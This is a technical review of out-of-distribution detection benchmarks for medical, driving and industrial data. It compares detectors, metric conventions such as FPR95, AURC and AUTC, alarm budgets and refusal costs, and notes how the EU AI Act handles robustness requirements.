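PRISM's results are more modest on near-OOD data alone, which leaves out the easy cases. It averages 79.8 on natural images, seventh of 23 detectors and just behind maximum softmax probability at 80.3. It ranks second on both medical images (87.2) and industrial images (91.5). Its near-OOD average over the three domains, 86.1, is still the highest, ahead of the all-layer Mahalanobis detector at 82.8 and Mahalanobis++ at 81.6.

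Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the detectors on 140 separate comparisons, each with one OOD dataset. PRISM had the best average rank, 3.0, followed by GRAM at 6.3, and the difference was statistically significant. PRISM's lead is probably real, but the test overstates its certainty because it treats the 140 comparisons as independent, when many reuse the same OOD images with a different classifier. Judging by the list of datasets, about half the comparisons involve extreme OOD data and about half come from ICONIC-444.

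### No driving data or sensor readings

The three-domain comparison includes no driving data or sensor time series, so it cannot show whether these rankings would hold in driving or industrial control. The results that agreed between a simulator and a sodium loop came from other detectors and covered only industrial sensors.

PRISM would also need changes before anyone could test it on driving or industrial control data. Obstacle benchmarks require a score for every pixel, but PRISM averages its features over the whole image, which would dilute the effect of a small crate on a large road. It also measures the distance to class averages, and a plant monitor trained only on normal operation has no fault classes to average. Treating all normal readings as one class would produce a single average, which might not resemble any of the operating modes in a plant that has several.

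## Do the benchmarks agree on what counts as out-of-distribution?

The benchmarks don't agree on what counts as out-of-distribution. One test in OpenOOD v1.5 penalises a detector for flagging a familiar object whose appearance has changed, while OpenMIBOOD rewards it for the same kind of flag. Other researchers reject both rules because they think a flag should mean that the model's answer is probably wrong.

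### Should a detector flag smoke?

Suppose a model that recognises surgical instruments receives 100 smoky images and classifies 90 of them correctly. (The figure is invented, because Gutbrod and colleagues report their classifier's performance only on clear images.) Detector A flags 80 of the smoky images, including eight of the ten the model misclassified. Detector B flags only ten, including nine the model misclassified.

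OpenMIBOOD treats smoke as something to detect, whereas the full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. Suppose detector A flags 80 of 100 smoky images and detector B flags 10. Detector A is better under OpenMIBOOD's rule, with a detection rate of 80% against 10%, but worse under the full-spectrum rule, which counts every one of those flags as a false alarm.

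Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum rule partly on practical grounds. A system usually withholds its answer when it flags an input, so detector A would discard 72 correct answers. Gutbrod and colleagues point to scarce medical training data, but they also want to measure detection and robustness separately because a combined test makes it harder to tell which has failed.

The two rules conflict less in AUROC than at a fixed threshold. OpenMIBOOD compares smoky images with clear ones, while the full-spectrum test compares unknown objects with everything else. A detector that gives every clear image a score of 0.1, every smoky image 0.5 and every image of an unknown instrument 0.9 therefore has an AUROC of 100 in both tests. But a hospital has to set its threshold either above or below 0.5, so the detector will either accept all the smoky images or flag them all.

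Real detectors seldom produce such a tidy order. ViM had an AUROC of 81.1 on heavy smoke but 68.4 on unfamiliar instruments in other gallbladder operations. It apparently gives heavy smoke higher anomaly scores than many unknown instruments. That raises its score for detecting covariate shift in OpenMIBOOD, but would lower its score in a full-spectrum version of the benchmark.

The same problem occurs on ImageNet. When Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted photographs to the in-distribution data, the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8. The smallest drop, from 72.9 to 66.2, was for MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into a two-level hierarchy.

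This dispute does not affect the main OpenMIBOOD ranking, which uses only near-OOD data. It matters to anyone who wants to combine benchmarks. The three-domain comparison by Krumpl and colleagues avoided it only by leaving out the covariate-shifted images.

### When does a change of appearance become something else?

The brain-scan benchmark shows how hard it is to separate covariate shift from near-OOD data. Its classifier was trained on T1-weighted MRI scans. Gutbrod and colleagues count T2-weighted scans, which come from the same kind of machine with settings that make fluid bright instead of dark, as covariate shift. They count CT scans from the same collection of patients as near-OOD, although those patients are still either cognitively normal or have Alzheimer's disease.

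Their reason is that CT makes calcium deposits easier to see and brain shrinkage harder to see, and both matter for the diagnosis. They therefore count a change of context as near-OOD if it is large enough that the classifier would probably become unreliable. This rule is sensible, but they did not measure the classifier's accuracy on either type of scan. A model trained only on T1-weighted scans might fail on T2-weighted ones too.

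Detection results cannot show which scans should count as out-of-distribution. The five best detectors in OpenMIBOOD all had AUROCs of 99.9 or more on both the T2-weighted MRI scans and the CT scans. Under a full-spectrum rule, flagging the CT scans would still be correct, but flagging the T2-weighted scans would be an error.

Gutbrod and colleagues discuss an alternative by Hong and colleagues, who divide shifts into covariate, semantic and contextual. Hong and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on X-rays may still work on low-contrast X-rays but will probably do much worse on CT scans. Both are covariate shifts in the older scheme because the classes stay the same, but a contextual category would separate them. Gutbrod and colleagues decided against this scheme because it doesn't account for some semantic shifts, such as those between species. A dividing cell in a dog's tumour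 is still a dividing cell, but it is not obvious that a model trained on human tissue should be expected to recognise it.

Smoke can also make it unclear whether an image should count as out-of-distribution. The annotators called smoke "medium" if the instrument was still clearly distinguishable and "heavy" if it was not. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not call a blurred dog an unknown object, but a surgeon might reasonably decline to name an instrument in heavy smoke, even though the image officially has a correct label.

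A formal definition does not remove the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues propose that a distribution is OOD if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of possible inputs and labels such that

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \epsilon \;\text{ for every } \epsilon > 0$$

Under this definition, new data are OOD if nearly all of them lie where the familiar data have no probability. The paper's example is a photograph of a car sent to a classifier of animals. But if the familiar data contain no smoke, the definition, taken literally, also makes smoky images of familiar instruments OOD, while the full-spectrum test in the same paper would make them in-distribution.

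Some researchers no longer draw a sharp boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand makes the difference between a heap and no heap. Its benchmark, IS-OOD, sorts test images into subsets by how far they have shifted in meaning and appearance. A graded test can show at what degree of shift a detector starts to react, but it doesn't establish where the detector should react. The grades also depend on the model used to measure the shift.

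### Obstacles on the road and faults in a plant

Driving benchmarks mix up three kinds of object. Some are rare examples of a class the model knows, as a strange-looking vehicle may be. Others, such as a crate, belong to no class it knows. The third kind are familiar objects that the car still has to avoid, such as a bicycle lying in the lane.

Shoeb and colleagues call a strange vehicle an anomaly and reserve "OOD" for objects from unknown categories, such as a crate, while acknowledging that the field has no agreed definition. A model may still classify an anomaly correctly, but it cannot do so for the crate because it has no category for it. A bicycle poses a different kind of problem when the danger comes from its location.

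The choice of definition affects which training methods are fair. Outlier exposure with pasted photographs is relevant training for finding any object that should not be on the road, because it teaches the model what objects in general look like. But if the task is to recognise categories the model has never encountered, every pasted category makes the test less strict. Shoeb and colleagues accept the justification for the first task but warn that models may overfit to the pasted objects.

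OOD segmentation differs from open-world segmentation, in which one model has to label the known objects and find the unknown ones at the same time. Researchers usually test the labelling of known objects on the original dataset and the detection of unknown ones on another, because they lack benchmarks with labels for both. Separate tests can't show how a model handles a scene that contains both, such as a pedestrian standing next to a fallen crate.

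In industry, the corresponding distinction is between a fault and a new operating mode. The readings alone may not be enough to tell them apart, but the operators know whether they changed the production plan. A benchmark that labels every departure from the training data as an anomaly would reward a detector for flagging either.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that detectors should not be judged by how well they separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution data. Papers on OOD detection usually say they want to stop classifiers from making silent mistakes, but their tests check whether a detector recognises data from another source, regardless of whether the classifier was wrong. A detector can therefore gain points for accepting a familiar image that the classifier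 got wrong, and for flagging a shifted image that the classifier got right.

In the smoke example, they judge each detector by which images it flagged. Detector B is clearly better because it catches nine of the ten errors with one needless alarm, while Detector A catches eight with 72.

Their protocol ranks images by the classifier's confidence, or by any other score, and accepts them from the most confident down. At each step it computes the error rate among the images accepted so far. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

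$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident images}}{k}$$

Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong, and that image has the third-highest confidence. The error rates for the top one, two, three and four images by confidence are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average to an AURC of about 0.15. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be about 0.06, a better score because lower is better.

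AURC also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. This matters because some methods change the classifier and so change which errors it makes. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict whether a classifier is right, ranked errors on small photographs better than a softmax score averaged over 50 runs with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the dropout version had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073.

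Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores from four research fields on six datasets, including photographs from wildlife cameras and slides of lymph node tissue. The shifts included image corruption, unfamiliar subclasses and entirely new classes. For new classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition, they removed misclassified images of familiar classes from the test so that the result would reflect only the new classes.

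No method from the literature beat the simple softmax baselines across the whole range. These are some of the results for a vision transformer, with AURC as a percentage:

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar subclasses | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Tissue slides, unfamiliar hospital | 6.3 | 9.5 |
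| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis score is better only on two of the three tests with new classes. This makes sense, because distance from the training data is little help in deciding which of two similar labels is correct.

The result depends partly on numerical precision. Computers often round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues avoided this by using 64-bit numbers. On one dataset, the usual 32-bit numbers reduced the softmax score's AUROC for finding errors from 94.4 to 88.9. Benchmarks that use 32-bit numbers may therefore underrate the softmax baseline, at least for vision transformers.

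The Mahalanobis score was the only detector in the study based on distances between features, and the study did not include nearest-neighbour or multi-layer methods, so it does not show that softmax confidence is enough for a hospital. Softmax confidence was also close to useless for detecting strokes in OpenMIBOOD, and a stroke scan labelled "normal" is an error under either definition.

### Should a system refuse inputs that it gets right?

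A classifier can give the correct answer by luck. In the brain-scan data, 944 of the 1,232 MRI scans show cognitively normal subjects. If the CT scans had the same mix, a classifier that called every CT scan "normal" would be right 77% of the time without having learned anything about CT. A test based only on errors would count those correct predictions as worth keeping, even though a hospital would have good reason to refuse all the CT scans.

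Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make room for both kinds of refusal. They are concerned with software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they separate three monitoring tasks:

- Operational design domain monitoring checks whether the system is working in the conditions that its engineers designed it for, such as a range of weather or positions.
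- OOD monitoring looks for inputs that differ from the training data.
- Out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for inputs on which this particular model will fail.

The last task is close to what Jaeger and colleagues want. Dario and colleagues cite Guérin and colleagues, who found that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for this task, because models can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. But Dario and colleagues keep the other two tasks. Suppose the engineers specified the runway detector for daylight only. If it finds the runway one night, the landing is still outside that specification, and one success is little evidence about the next night.

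This division also helps with industrial plants. A planned operating mode that the plant has never run lies inside the design domain but outside the training data. Engineers would then respond to an alarm by collecting more data, not by looking for a leak. Counting a model's errors wouldn't help much here, because many plant monitors have no classifier. Jaeger and colleagues ask for error-based tests only where there is a classifier to check.

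A system that refuses everything outside the design domain will reject many inputs it could have handled. In the smoke example, a rule that allowed only clear images would prevent 10 errors but lose 90 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a refusal, which an image benchmark does not measure.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more fundamentally that a classifier trained only on familiar classes need not learn the features that would distinguish an unfamiliar one. Scores based on the classifier's outputs measure its uncertainty about which known label to choose, while scores based on its features measure whether those features are unusual. Neither kind of score tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

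In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the network's representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. When used to detect the dogs as out-of-distribution, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing.

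Uncertainty can also mislead when an image is in-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Scores based on the classifier's output separated these photographs from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 60.

This second example is less damaging if the aim is to catch errors. The classifier may well get a photograph with several plausible labels wrong, so Jaeger and colleagues would often want it to have a low confidence score. The dogs are a problem on either view, because the network will call most of them cats, and neither its features nor its confidence may give any warning.

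Li and colleagues also tested how much information the features contain. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones, and treated its remaining errors as unavoidable. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test was more than five points below perfect. Using only the most useful directions in the features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average for four ImageNet models, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

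The usual remedies did not solve the problem either. When they gave a network an extra "unknown" class and trained it with pictures of cups and skyscrapers, it classified bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which resembled the porcupines among its known classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. They object to this loss because they often prefer a model that can handle images from another hospital to one that only flags them. On that point they are closer to Zhang and colleagues than to Gutbrod and colleagues.

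One might expect a model of the familiar data itself to do better, since it can estimate how probable an input is. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example why this can fail. Let familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data finds an input more suspicious the further it lies from 0 in either direction, which works out at an AUROC of 85.5. A badly wrong model centred far to the left finds larger values more suspicious, and its AUROC is 92.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on

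$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of familiar data says nothing about the numerator.

Zhang and Wischik partly answer this in an earlier paper, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They defend likelihood ratios, which compare an input's probability under two models, as a principled method and not just a patch for failed density models. This is compatible with the formula above. But a ratio needs a second model to represent unfamiliar data, so somebody still has to decide what such data might look like.

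The claim that some errors are unavoidable is also too strong. A linear classifier may miss differences that a more flexible one would find. Li and colleagues define features as the output of the second-to-last layer, while some of the best detectors on medical and industrial images also use earlier layers. Li and colleagues show that a detector built on a classifier comes with no guarantee, but not that it will fail on the particular inputs a hospital or factory expects. A proxy that works on those inputs may be good enough.

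### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

All these definitions are harder to apply to foundation models, which learn from vast collections of data before being adapted to a task. Even if a benchmark's own training images contain no crates, the images that CLIP or DINOv2 learned from may include them, and nobody else can check if the developers have not published those images.

OpenOOD v1.5 normally trains its classifiers on the benchmark's own training images, but a footnote exempts CLIP and DINOv2, which had already been trained on large amounts of other data. DINOv2 with a linear output layer did better than an ImageNet classifier of the same size on every OOD test. CLIP was much better on far-OOD data, but there was no clear result on near-OOD data. The comparison can't show whether pretraining helped by giving the models better features in general or by including the very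 classes that the test treats as unknown.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes can be easy to miss even when the pretraining data are public. The vision transformer that Jaeger and colleagues used with the Mahalanobis score had been pretrained on ImageNet, and some of their "new" classes came from Tiny ImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet. The network had probably learned those classes during pretraining.

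OpenMIBOOD's classifiers are unlikely to have seen the test's stroke scans or surgical instruments during pretraining. The classifiers for tumour slides and surgery started from ImageNet weights, and the brain-scan classifier started from weights trained on videos of human actions. If they had started from a medical foundation model trained on undisclosed hospital records, readers could not judge whether the model had already seen such images.

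Some newer detectors count an input as OOD if it matches none of the class names on a list, whatever the model learned earlier. According to *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), existing methods commonly turn the names of the known classes into vectors and compare each image with them, without any in-distribution training images. This definition is workable for a sorting machine with a fixed list of products. It is less useful for warning that an input is unfamiliar to the model, since the model may have learned from thousands of pictures of crates and a crate would still count as OOD if it were not on the list.

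Another option is to test on images that did not exist when the model was trained. The IS-OOD benchmark includes generated images, although they are meant to add variety in appearance. ICONIC-444 consists of new photographs from a sorting machine, so older models are unlikely to have learned from them. But those models have almost certainly learned from other pictures of almonds and cigarette butts, so the classes can still be familiar even though the photographs are new.

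## What do the reported scores say about use in practice?

A hospital, carmaker or plant can seldom work out from a published score how many alarms a detector will raise, or how many of them will be right. These numbers also depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how often the system makes a decision. Some scores are hard to compare with each other because papers use the same name for two different quantities.

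### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so its meaning depends on which group counts as positive. If ID inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise false alarms when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

The two values can be far apart for the same detector. Let its ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its OOD scores one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Accepting 95% of ID inputs puts the threshold at 1.645, and the share of OOD inputs missed is

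$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.645 - 2}{2}\right) \approx 0.43$$

Catching 95% of OOD inputs puts the threshold at $2 - 1.645 \times 2 = -1.29$, and the share of ID inputs flagged is

$$1 - \Phi(-1.29) \approx 0.90$$

One paper could correctly report an FPR95 of 43% and another 90%, because the two groups' scores are unequally spread. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, both versions of the metric would give 36%.

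The choice of convention does not follow the field:

| Benchmark | What the 95% refers to | What FPR95 counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, 2022 (Yang and colleagues) | ID images accepted | Missed OOD images |
| OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | OOD images caught | False alarms |
| OpenMIBOOD, as defined in the text (Gutbrod and colleagues) | ID images accepted | Missed OOD images |
| OpenMIBOOD, published tumour-slide values | OOD images caught | False alarms |
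| Road obstacles (Shoeb and colleagues) | OOD pixels caught | False alarms |

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found that some papers do not state their convention. In software, the Python library `detectors` treats ID inputs as positive, while another library, `probly`, treats OOD inputs as positive. A researcher who switches from one to the other could change the metric without noticing.

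OpenMIBOOD's values for tumour slides have their own row because they don't seem to follow the written definition. They are multiples of 1/251, which suggests that they are the fraction of the 251 in-distribution test images that caused false alarms.

Only the version that accepts 95% of ID inputs uses a threshold that a developer could set without OOD examples. The other version needs a new threshold for every OOD dataset. If the example above had a second group of OOD inputs, with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, catching 95% of that group would put the threshold at 4.36. There would be almost no false alarms at that threshold, so the FPR95 for the second group would be close to zero, but the same threshold would catch only 12% of the first group. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend one threshold for all the OOD datasets in a test, chosen without using any of them.

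### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. Among a million inputs, it raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms are right. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

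The precision of this detector varies enormously with the mix of inputs:

| OOD inputs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 59 for every ID input | 99.9% |
| One for every ID input | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

The first row uses the average proportions of OpenMIBOOD's surgical benchmark. In their main tables, Gutbrod and colleagues report the harmonic mean of two AUPRCs, one treating each group as the positive class, so that a good value for one can't hide a poor value for the other. This makes the summary fairer but does not correct the unrealistic proportions.

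If one input in 1,000 is OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. A detector with an excellent AUROC may have a false-alarm rate far above that.

Whether staff can cope with a given rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. One decision every 30 seconds is 2,880 a day. If nearly all readings are normal and each false alarm takes ten minutes to check (an invented figure), the workload is:

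| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 144 | 24 hours |

With a false alarm rate of 5%, some systems would need somebody to check alarms around the clock. A hospital that runs 20 brain scans a day would get about one false alarm daily at that rate, which may be acceptable. A car that checks ten camera images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

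These figures are counts of flagged decisions, not of separate interruptions. Consecutive images from a car look very similar, so one odd shadow might cause all 36 flags. A benchmark for cars or industrial plants would be more informative if it also reported the number of separate false incidents per hour or day.

### Three metrics, three winners

Metrics can contradict each other on the same data. In the results that Shoeb and colleagues collected for Lost and Found, each of these methods is the best of 16 by a different metric:

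| Method | AUPRC (pixels) | FPR95 (pixels) | Mean F1 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | **85.1** | 4.46 | 44.4 |
| UEM | 81.0 | **1.45** | 46.5 |
| LR | 83.7 | 100.00 | **72.6** |

LR finds objects best, but its FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible. It would have to flag every pixel of ordinary road to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

Object-level scoring, which counts obstacles instead of pixels, starts by measuring how well the flagged area matches each object:

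$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of pixels in the object, $\hat{K}(k)$ is the union of all flagged regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ contains the pixels of the other unknown objects. Removing $A(k)$ means that a flagged region covering two neighbouring objects loses nothing for the overlap with the neighbour. An object counts as found if its sIoU is above a limit $\tau$. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the share of its area on real obstacles is $\tau$ or less. The F1 score then combines found objects (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed objects (FN):

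$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

The published figure is an average over several values of $\tau$.

If an image contains a crate of 1,840 pixels and two bottles of 80 pixels each, a detector that outlines the crate perfectly and misses both bottles catches 92% of the obstacle pixels. But it finds only one of the three objects, so its object-level F1 is $2/(2+0+2) = 0.5$.

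The LR paper, *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024), suggests why the method's scores differ so much. LR divides the image into segments with Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines whatever lies at a given point. It then compares how likely each segment is to be an obstacle or open road. The points given to SAM form a regular grid, so a small object between them may not get its own segment. The paper attributes LR's relatively high false-negative rate to these missed objects.

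They probably also explain the FPR95 of 100. If 6% of the obstacle pixels have no segment and share the lowest possible score with the road, any threshold above that score catches at most 94% of them, so reaching 95% requires flagging every pixel.

At the threshold used for the object scores, an average of 95.9% of the area of LR's flagged regions lies on real obstacles, so in normal use LR would not flag large areas of road by mistake. But a carmaker that needed to catch 95% of obstacle pixels on such roads could not do so by adjusting the threshold. This weakness depends on the objects and scenes in the test, since LR has an FPR95 of only 0.20 on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

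Shoeb and colleagues point out that the benchmarks discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels when computing object-level scores. This removes some noise, but it also discards correct detections of small debris and leaves scattered false alarms unpenalised. On the obstacle track, the object-level scores also use whichever threshold gives the best pixel-level F1 on the labelled test data. A developer would rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to find that threshold, and some methods get much worse if the threshold is slightly off.

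### Late alarms in time series

In sensor data, the equivalent of an object is an event, such as a fault or an attack, with a start and an end. Point adjustment, the scoring rule that gave random detectors high scores on water-plant data, counts a whole event as detected if the detector flags any reading in it.

In a ten-minute attack with one reading per second, a detector that raises a single alarm, on the last reading, has a recall of 1/600 and an F1 of about 0.003 without point adjustment. With point adjustment, its F1 is 1, although the operators learn of the attack only as it ends. Point adjustment inflates scores most for long events. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random is almost certain to flag at least one during a ten-minute attack, but has only a 45% chance of doing so during a one-minute attack.

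Detection delay, the time from the start of an event to the first alarm, would show whether a detector responds too late. Benchmarks need to report it alongside the share of events detected, because a missed event has no delay to average. Otherwise, a detector that caught only one obvious fault out of ten, in ten seconds, would look better than one that caught nine with an average delay of two minutes. The measured delay also depends on whether timing starts when the fault begins or when it first affects a sensor. A plant's engineers have to decide how long a delay they can tolerate, since a slow leak leaves much more time to respond than a runaway reaction.

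There is a trade-off between delay and false alarms. An operator could require three suspicious decisions in a row before the alarm sounds, which adds at least a minute if decisions are 30 seconds apart. If false flags were independent and occurred 1% of the time, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. Real readings change slowly, so false flags tend to follow one another and the benefit is smaller.

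### When a higher AUROC means fewer detections

Threshold-free scores such as AUROC are useful in early research, when nobody yet knows where a detector will be used. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, and researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. But it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no operator would accept.

The detector from the FPR95 example shows why this matters. Its OOD scores have a standard deviation of 2. Compare it with a second detector that is identical except that its OOD scores have a standard deviation of 1:

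| | Wide OOD scores | Narrow OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 81 | 92 |
| OOD caught with 5% false alarms | 57% | 64% |
| OOD caught with 1% false alarms | 44% | 37% |
| OOD caught with 0.1% false alarms | 29% | 14% |

The second detector has a much higher AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it detects only half as many OOD inputs as the first. The first gives very high scores to more OOD inputs, and a strict threshold flags only inputs with very high scores.

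This is the argument for measuring detection under an alarm budget, as Blakely did for industrial control, with the limit set in advance at a number of alarms that control-room staff could handle. He also objects to F1 because it measures performance at a single threshold that nobody chose for its alarm rate.

Testing a strict false-alarm budget requires a lot of ID data. OpenMIBOOD has 251 ID test images for tumours, so the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate it can measure is 1/251, or 0.4%, which is too high to test a budget of 0.1%. With 10,000 independent ID images, a detector at that budget would raise about ten false alarms, give or take three, so even this estimate would be rough. The rate can also rise later if the plant or the scanner changes.

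Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores the size of the gap between a detector's ID and OOD scores. Two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC of 100 even if one has a wide gap and the other almost none. With the narrow gap, a small mistake in the threshold could cause many errors. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so lower is better. In their hypothetical example, the AUTC was 5.2 for the detector with the wide gap and 42.7 for the other.

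Stretching the middle of the score range would widen the gap between the two groups' scores and improve the AUTC, but it would leave the AUROC unchanged because the detector would be no better at telling the groups apart. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and recommend also reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold. Those two rates are probably more useful to a hospital or plant than the AUTC.

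### What a refusal costs

An alarm budget limits false alarms but does not show whether refusing an input prevents a mistake. If the system has a classifier, a risk-coverage curve can show this. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the average risk over the curve, as the main score, but say that some uses may call for a particular range of coverage or even a single point on the curve.

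For example, a hospital whose radiologists have time to review 10% of scans needs to know the risk at 90% coverage. The invented figures below are for two systems that each process 1,000 scans and would each get 100 wrong if they accepted every scan. A silent error counts as a loss of 50 units, and a reviewer corrects every error in the scans a system refuses.

| Scans accepted | Silent errors, A / B | Total cost if a review costs 1, A / B | Total cost if a review costs 20, A / B |
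|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 |
| 900 | 54 / 45 | 2,800 / 2,350 | 4,700 / 4,250 |
| 500 | 5 / 15 | 750 / 1,250 | 10,250 / 10,750 |

With cheap reviews, the best choice in the table is system A with half of the scans refused. With expensive reviews, it is system B with a tenth refused. Neither AUROC nor AURC could settle this, because neither includes the cost of a review. If a system could estimate its own probability of error accurately, it should refuse an input whenever

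$$P(\text{error}) > \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

That is 2% with the cheap reviews and 40% with the expensive ones.

The assumption that reviewers catch every error is optimistic. When only 1.9% of alarms are correct, staff have to dismiss more than 50 false alarms for every real one, and they may start to dismiss the real ones too.

The fallback itself can also be dangerous. A car that stops for a false alarm on a motorway could cause a collision, though the same stop in a car park would cause little trouble. The right response also depends on the object, and Shoeb and colleagues note that avoiding an animal is different from avoiding lost cargo. They found little research on how obstacle detection affects a car's planning.

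Improving detection can make a model less accurate at its ordinary task. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, training two methods with pasted objects reduced the accuracy of ordinary road labelling (mIoU) by 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points. Unknown obstacles are rare, but this loss affects the labelling of every road the car drives on.

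## What do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Most safety rules for AI describe how developers should build, document and monitor a system, but let them choose the tests. None of the documents in this table names a benchmark dataset, and only IEC 61508, an industrial standard older than modern deep learning, sets numerical limits on failure.

| Instrument | What it covers | Metric | Threshold |
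|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI in the EU | Provider chooses and declares it | "Appropriate" level |
| FDA guidance | AI in medical devices in the United States | Manufacturer proposes it | Manufacturer proposes it |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicle hazards without a malfunction | Developer chooses it | Developer sets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Developer chooses it | Developer sets it |
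| UL 4600 | Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products | Developer chooses it | Developer sets it |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety equipment in industry | Probability of dangerous failure | Four fixed bands |

### The EU AI Act

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics and results in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify which metrics to use or what results are sufficient. It also requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

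Article 15 does not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also applies differently to the three fields. Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk medical devices, unless the Commission finds that device law already gives equal protection. Cars come under their own sector's legislation, which is eventually supposed to include corresponding requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same arrangement, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

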